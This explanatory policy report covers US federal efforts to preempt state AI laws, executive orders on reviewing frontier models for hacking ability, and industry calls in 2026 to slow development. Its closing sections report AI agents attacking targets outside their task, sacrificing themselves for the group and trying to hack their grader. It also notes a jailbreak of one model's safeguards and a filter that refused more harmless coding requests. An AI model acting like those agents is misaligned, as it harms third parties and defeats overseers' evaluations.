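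SB 53 gives California some of the information that the federal government gave up in January 2025. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers a finished model that a company has withheld from the public, while Commerce's draft rule would not have covered it.

Its duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the duty might not cover a model that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody. Such a break-in could qualify as an "SI control incident" under the federal agencies' October 2026 guidance, but that guidance is voluntary.

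The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have forced a company to withhold such a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the ban. The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours.

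Illinois went further than either. Its law requires an independent auditor to review whether a developer follows its own policies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). An auditor could notice that a lab had trained past its own stopping condition, whereas California's attorney general might learn of it only from a whistleblower.

A lab that halted because its framework required it to would be following state law as well as its own judgment. The halt would still be voluntary, because the company wrote the condition itself. Federal preemption would remove the legal pressure on the company to follow its framework.

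### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill. They chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But its provisions must concern federal money, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants. Under that version, a state could have kept enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the grant.

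The moratorium would have displaced state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The House version would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53 until 2035.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Addicting Info attributes the defeat to objections about child safety and states' rights from both parties and from Republican governors. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) mentions fears for a Tennessee law that protects country musicians and for laws against child sexual abuse material. None of these objections had much to do with frontier models. The opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed.

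Three weeks later, in the AI Action Plan, the administration threatened to limit funding for states with AI laws it considered burdensome. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which few members of Congress like to vote against. This failed in early December, and within days Trump acted without Congress.

### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to sustain and enhance dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The January order had set the same goal without specifying light regulation or any other means.

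The order gives federal officials six tools to use against state laws.

| Tool | What officials must do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court | A judge must agree that a law is unconstitutional or already preempted |
| List of "onerous" laws | Commerce identifies laws that conflict with the policy | The list has no legal force of its own |
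| Broadband money | Commerce makes listed states ineligible for "non-deployment" funds | Applies to part of one programme, on terms set by Congress |
| Other grants | Agencies consider asking states not to enforce AI laws while they receive a grant | Applies only to discretionary grants |
| Federal reporting standard | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a standard that would override state ones | The FCC has only the powers Congress gave it |
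| Rule against deception | The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | Courts can disagree with a policy statement |

None of these tools cancels a state law. A president can tell federal employees to sue California but cannot order the state to stop enforcing its statutes. California's SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized major outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws.

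The attorney general set up the task force in a Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026. It could challenge state AI laws for interfering with interstate commerce or conflicting with existing federal regulations, among other grounds, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The second ground requires a federal regulation that the state law conflicts with, which is awkward for an administration that has been removing federal AI rules. The federal government had no binding safety rule for frontier developers that SB 53 could contradict.

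The commerce argument is also hard to make. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. A state law is not unconstitutional just because companies elsewhere have to change what they do.

Trump's order comes closest to SB 53 where it tells Commerce to list state laws that may "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution. A developer could argue that California violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak when it makes it publish a framework. But the First Amendment also binds the federal government, so a developer could make the same argument against the reporting standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider.

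The tools also depend on one another. Commerce had until 11 March 2026 to publish its list, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that spring that Commerce had not done so. Without the list, no state could lose broadband money for being on it, and the FCC's 90-day deadline to open its proceeding did not start.

The threat to withhold broadband money was weaker than it first appeared. The Markup put California's potential share of the programme at $1.8 billion, but the state had committed much of that to specific projects earlier in December. In June 2026 ABC News reported no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state. It also reported no sign of court action, but this overlooked the Colorado case. States had introduced more AI bills than in the year before. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, described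 her state as "pretty independent".

### Colorado as the test case

Trump's order singled out only one state law, Colorado's SB24-205. The state passed it in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of race, sex or another protected trait. The act covered systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It gave the administration its first chance to test the order in court, although it did not deal with frontier models or when to stop training them.

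Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists the grounds as free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

The Justice Department (2026) relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how far government can treat people differently by race or sex. It argued that companies would have to take race and sex into account to meet Colorado's requirement that they prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. It also argued that Colorado permitted one kind of discrimination while banning another, because the state exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past injustice. The department's press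 release connected the case to "America's success in the AI race".

Whatever its merits, this argument would not help much against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't require developers to equalise anything between groups. The administration picked a law that it opposed politically and already had a constitutional theory against. Frontier developers would have learned little from a win about whether their published frameworks were enforceable.

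In the event there was no ruling. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to put the case on hold. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) has three main effects:

- Weiser may not start enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. (A preliminary injunction blocks a law while the case continues.)
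- xAI must ask for that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.
- All other deadlines in the case wait until then.

Colorado then replaced the law. A state working group had proposed a much narrower version on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Lawmakers introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal and replacement to 14 May. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Colorado had already delayed the old act after complaints from industry, so the Justice Department was at most partly responsible.

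Under the new act, companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they can have incorrect data corrected and ask for human review. The act drops many of the provisions that the Justice Department had attacked. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal against state laws still cited the repealed Colorado act.

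The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Weiser will probably be unable to enforce it that day. The state's rules were still in draft on 26 October 2026, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. If Colorado adopted final rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file its motion. If the court then ruled on 12 March, Weiser could act only on violations after 26 March, so the order excuses earlier violations as well as delaying enforcement. Its wording does not limit it to xAI.

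Colorado agreed to a court order that has given companies much of what they would have got from winning, though the court never decided whether the law was constitutional. The same could happen to SB 53 if California expects a long and expensive fight with the federal government and agrees not to enforce the law in the meantime. A lab's published stopping conditions would then be no more binding than they were in 2023.

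But states do not always give way, and a company cannot count on a lawsuit to suspend a state law. In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The refusal leaves the free-speech question largely open, and xAI appealed.

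### The White House framework and the House draft

Lawsuits can remove state laws only one at a time, so Trump also needed Congress. In his December order, he told two advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. The draft had to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. Child safety is the only kind of safety the order mentions, and it did not exempt laws on frontier models.

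The White House published the result in 2026 as a "national policy framework". It urged Congress to preempt state laws that were inconsistent with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Like the AI Action Plan, it was a nonbinding recommendation.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes its preemption as covering state laws "related to AI development". The draft would therefore probably have suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate how companies build and test frontier models. Colorado's act had a better chance of surviving because it regulates how AI is used, for example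 by banks judging loan applications.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered something in exchange. It would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Whether this was a good trade for safety depends on what the auditors would check. An audit against a company's own framework would have much the same effect as the Illinois law. An audit against a federal standard could be stricter, but someone would first have to write that standard.

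House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". ABC News reported that key Republicans also criticised it harshly.

Obernolte and Trahan then led the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House, including one with incident reporting and outside audits for advanced developers, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

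### Is there a patchwork?

The administration's main argument for preemption, which Trump makes in his order, is that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He adds that start-ups can least afford the cost of complying with all of them. David Sacks said the order would let the government push back against "the most onerous and excessive state regulation".

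The complaint is reasonable for laws about automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's new act with California's rules on the same subject, which take effect on the same day. The two differ when a firm uses software to rank job applicants and a recruiter reads the ranking and the applications before deciding whom to hire. California's rules don't apply if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers the other information and has the authority to overrule the ranking. Colorado's act applies if the ranking had more than a trivial influence on the outcome. California also exempts many small businesses, while Colorado covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. A small company operating in both states therefore needs a separate legal analysis of the same software for each state.

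The complaint is much weaker for frontier developers. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws aimed at the largest of them, and Massachusetts was negotiating a fourth. New York had deliberately brought its law closer to California's, and Illinois had borrowed from both. A company that writes one framework and follows it has done most of what all three laws require. The part of the argument about start-ups doesn't apply to California's SB 53, because start-ups fall below its revenue threshold.

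A better argument for a single national rule than the cost of compliance is that a developer cannot sensibly train one frontier model for California and another for Texas. If a California law makes it keep a promise to stop, the model is delayed for everyone, including people who cannot vote for California's legislature. An official who thinks every lost week helps China can reasonably want that decision made in Washington. But this argument supports a federal rule on frontier models, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain. It is also less persuasive when the company chose the stopping condition itself.

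The usual reply to calls for preemption is that states act because Congress has not. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could add to but not go below. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". State laws could still differ above that federal minimum, so companies that want one rulebook would not get one.

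Vance's question about whom a rule serves also applies to preemption, because two large incumbents, OpenAI and Google, had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. An official who consistently distrusted incumbents would have examined preemption at least as sceptically as a lab's appeal for safety rules.

### The Republican split

Trump could not get preemption through a Congress that his own party controlled. Most Republicans who supported preemption put the AI race between nations first. They included Obernolte, Cruz, the House leadership and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen. Among Republican opponents, governors wanted to keep their states' powers, while social conservatives worried about how chatbots affect children and distrusted large technology companies for much the same reasons as Vance.

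Republican-led states also regulate AI, which makes it hard to blame regulation on Democrats. In 2025, 27 states passed more than 70 AI laws, according to a count that The Markup cites. California passed the most, followed by four Republican-led states: Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously. In polls that autumn, about four in five Californians, and a similar share of Americans, put safety ahead of innovation. Such questions are easy to agree with, and the answers do not settle which level of government should regulate AI, but the results gave Republicans little reason to fear voters if they broke with Trump.

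The divide widened after the break-ins of summer 2026. In September John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, prepared a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had his own safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected neither bill to advance soon. A senator who wants an off switch for AI may not want companies to slow down, but is unlikely to regard a halt as disloyal merely because it causes delay.

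### Where matters stood in December 2026

By the end of the year, the debate in Congress had shifted from whether to override state AI laws to how strictly the federal government should regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
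|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards; Commerce could block release |
| Power to set the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
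| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues call the last row "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Only six months earlier, Trahan and Obernolte had co-written a three-year freeze on state laws. Obernolte had not joined her revised bill. Of the bills listed, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, and it was still a discussion draft.

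Under the SAFE AI Act, a lab that wanted to slow down but worried about losing ground to rivals could ask the government to slow all of them. CAISI could limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other inputs developers use. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which might rule out fully automated AI research. Commerce's emergency powers to order a halt would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to start.

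Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. If so, Vance was right to ask what an incumbent gains from the rules it proposes. But his theory predicts that Anthropic would ask for heavy rules that crush its competitors, and the draft looked more like an attempt to limit Anthropic's own regulatory burden.

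The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which makes preemption without strong federal rules even less likely. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the elections "won't end America's AI patchwork" but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto any such standard. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three proposals will probably have to start again.

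## The June 2026 order on frontier models

While Congress argued over state laws, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a White House review of frontier models. It invites developers to show the government their models most capable of hacking before release. In January 2025 Trump had ended a requirement to report test results, but his officials now wanted access to the models themselves because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

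### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

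Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did this so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

This was a partial voluntary halt at the release stage. Anthropic had finished training the model and planned to charge participants for use beyond $100 million in free credits. It expected the benefit to be temporary. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said other companies would have similar systems "in a few months", and that Chinese models with published weights would follow within a year to eighteen months after that.

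### How officials took it

Officials had little reason to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. In February Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its products after the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. A judge blocked that directive in March.

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before, but he told people to "take this seriously". He said that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is "part of their Chicken Little routine", and that this time the danger was "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, including those an attacker can use. Vance had put much the same question to governments in Paris, but Sacks answered it by looking at the danger instead of the company's motives.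 Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model and called it a "step up" over earlier ones.

On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was due to talk to Dario Amodei about Mythos. The White House called that day's meeting with Anthropic "productive and constructive". When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). By then the administration was seeking wider access to the model for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

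The White House was less keen on access for others. At the end of April, three weeks after withholding its best model, Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more organisations access to it, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected on grounds of security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

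### The draft Trump withdrew

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future models might be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied a power that no federal agency had held over AI models.

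The draft order that leaked later in May was much milder. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. Görgen describes the draft as a compromise. Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, saw Mythos as a national security emergency. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted to strengthen American computer systems and leave American labs alone, and he worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

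Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. He spoke with Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg between the previous evening and that morning, and called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

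According to Semafor, officials at Hassett's own council and members of Vance's staff sided with the objectors, while OpenAI supported the order. Vance had warned about incumbents who ask for rules, but Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop this one, and both run incumbent companies whose models the government might have wanted to review.

### What changed by 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found it nearly identical to the draft. Both versions included the clause against mandatory licensing, so the voluntary wording was not a concession to the critics. The notable change was to the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30.

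The shorter window satisfied Sacks, who called it "a game changer" because labs could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). A lab usually spends some weeks on final tests before a launch, and a 30-day review can run alongside them. A 90-day review would more often have delayed the launch.

### How the review works

Section 3 of the order, in the text that the White House published, sets out the following process.

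1. Several agencies, including the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting Cairncross, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
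3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", whether for developing a model or for releasing one.

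The order's 30 days end when a model is released to partners, though news reports often described them as ending at public release. If a lab planned to release a model to partners on 1 August and to the public on 1 September, government access could start on 2 July, 61 days before the public launch. The order sets no minimum period between the two releases, so the lab could also shorten that month to a day.

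Biden's order required companies to report, used a published compute threshold, and gave the government test results but not the model. Trump's order is voluntary and uses a secret threshold based on what a model can do, but it offers the government the model itself. A capability threshold targets risk more directly than a compute threshold, but this one measures only hacking ability. A model that could help make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

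The order puts an intelligence agency in charge and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, a consulting role. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold. Görgen objects that a model the NSA has tested in secret has not passed a safety review, and that the agency will learn what the model can do before the public does. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it has uses besides defence for a model that is good at hacking.

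The order also doesn't specify what happens if the test results are alarming. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls it "anybody's guess" what happens if the two sides still disagree when the 30 days run out. Formally, the developer can go ahead. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues find no penalty for staying out of the process, but warn that a company that does so might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

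The agencies finished the detailed framework around the deadline at the start of August, and the White House decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026). An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

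The secrecy also makes a voluntary halt harder for outsiders to judge. If a lab delayed a model because the NSA had found it over the threshold, the public could not tell whether that was the real reason or an excuse for a late product.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened over two developers' models before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

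A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the order. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method exposed a few flaws that weaker models could also find. In one case, Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

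Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had compared, which makes its account easier to check than that of the unnamed officials. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The officials also complained that Anthropic had brushed off their first warnings. A source close to the company denied this, saying that in its first call the government gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

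Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after almost nineteen days offline.

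Commerce did all of this under its power over exports, not the June order, and acted through the same bureau that had drafted Biden's reporting rule. Sources told Fox Business, however, that officials had described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the order's first test case. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce had therefore imposed a licence requirement ten days after Trump ruled out licensing under the June order, and in practice it took the models away from Americans as well.

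Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It adds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

### GPT-5.6

The government was gentler with OpenAI. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

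OpenAI's own rules did not call for the delay. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, so it stayed below the critical level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI still agreed to the request, but it described the limited launch as a short-term step and said that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default". It shared the names of proposed customers with officials, who gave feedback.

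CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited release. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The official was probably right that the law required no permission, but OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's best models off the market, which must have made refusing look risky.

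Dean Ball, who drafted much of the AI Action Plan, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

### Retreat or exception

Roytburg and Nolan see a "striking reversal" by an administration that had dropped Biden's requirement to report test results on its first day. The events of June support them, since Biden's officials never took a model off the market or asked to see a customer list. Trump officials also admitted in private that a total hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

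The administration presented the order as a continuation of its policy. The order's first section repeats the aim of "global AI dominance". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the new order alongside the revocation of Biden's policies and the order against state AI laws. The White House science office said "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Sacks said that the order would cover only models with a marked jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not routine updates.

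The second reading fits better, at least for 2026. A government that wants its country to dominate has good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from rivals, and Vance had already promised in Paris to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. Trump withdrew the May draft because he thought it threatened the lead over China, and he signed the order once the review was short enough not to threaten that lead. Both interventions concerned hacking and ended within three weeks. A delay over some other danger, or a request to stop training, would have been stronger evidence of a retreat.

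But it is unclear which models the exception covers. GPT-5.6 was numbered as a routine update and seemed slightly weaker than the existing Mythos 5, yet officials still wanted it held back. OpenAI did say that the model's largest gains were in cybersecurity. If Sacks is right that hacking ability grows with coding ability, every new frontier model will soon be as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview was. The NSA will then have to keep raising its secret threshold or review them all. Adam Thierer, who had criticised Biden for acting without Congress, warned that open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

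### The reasons for delay that officials accepted

| Model | Who restricted it | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking ability, and no adequate safeguards yet | No end date; selected organisations had access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos | 26 June to 9 July |

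In each case officials accepted that a model's skill at hacking could justify keeping it from the public. They also accepted holding a model back so that a lab could repair a safeguard or the government could finish its tests. With Fable 5 they blamed the lab for not acting soon enough. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided the export controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns. If the company had withdrawn Fable 5 on the first call, it would have been making a voluntary halt that officials had asked for.

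Officials were willing to wait longest for Mythos Preview, which had no release date. They also lost the least from this restriction, because the model already existed, American companies were using it to repair their software, and federal agencies could hope to use it too. A lab that cancelled a training run would have no model to share.

All of these reasons concern misuse. A spy or a criminal might get hold of the model, and officials could reduce that danger by controlling access. Nobody in these cases delayed a model because of what it might do on its own. When the break-ins by AI models became public later that summer, the secret framework was nearly finished, and the only ability measured under the order behind it was hacking.

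## The calls to slow down in September 2026 and the government's answer

By September 2026 the federal government had a process for reviewing models that are good at hacking, but none for deciding what to do about models that act against their instructions. That month the head of Anthropic argued that the whole industry had to slow down to deal with models that disobey, and that companies would need the government's help to do this legally. Officials answered that a worried company could slow down by itself, but rejected letting rivals agree to slow down together. On 29 September Trump had six companies sign a short promise to control and audit themselves.

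### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

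The second reason is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the grader that was scoring its work. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable group with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

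The break-in happened, but the six-to-twelve-month figure is Amodei's own guess. It assumes that developers would not get much better at controlling their agents in the meantime, and he wants them to use the extra time to improve that control.

Amodei did not think a pause would be useful when campaigners called for one in 2023. Models were then too weak, he writes, to teach anyone much about how they might go wrong, and slowing down to work on the problem would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

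The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
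2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
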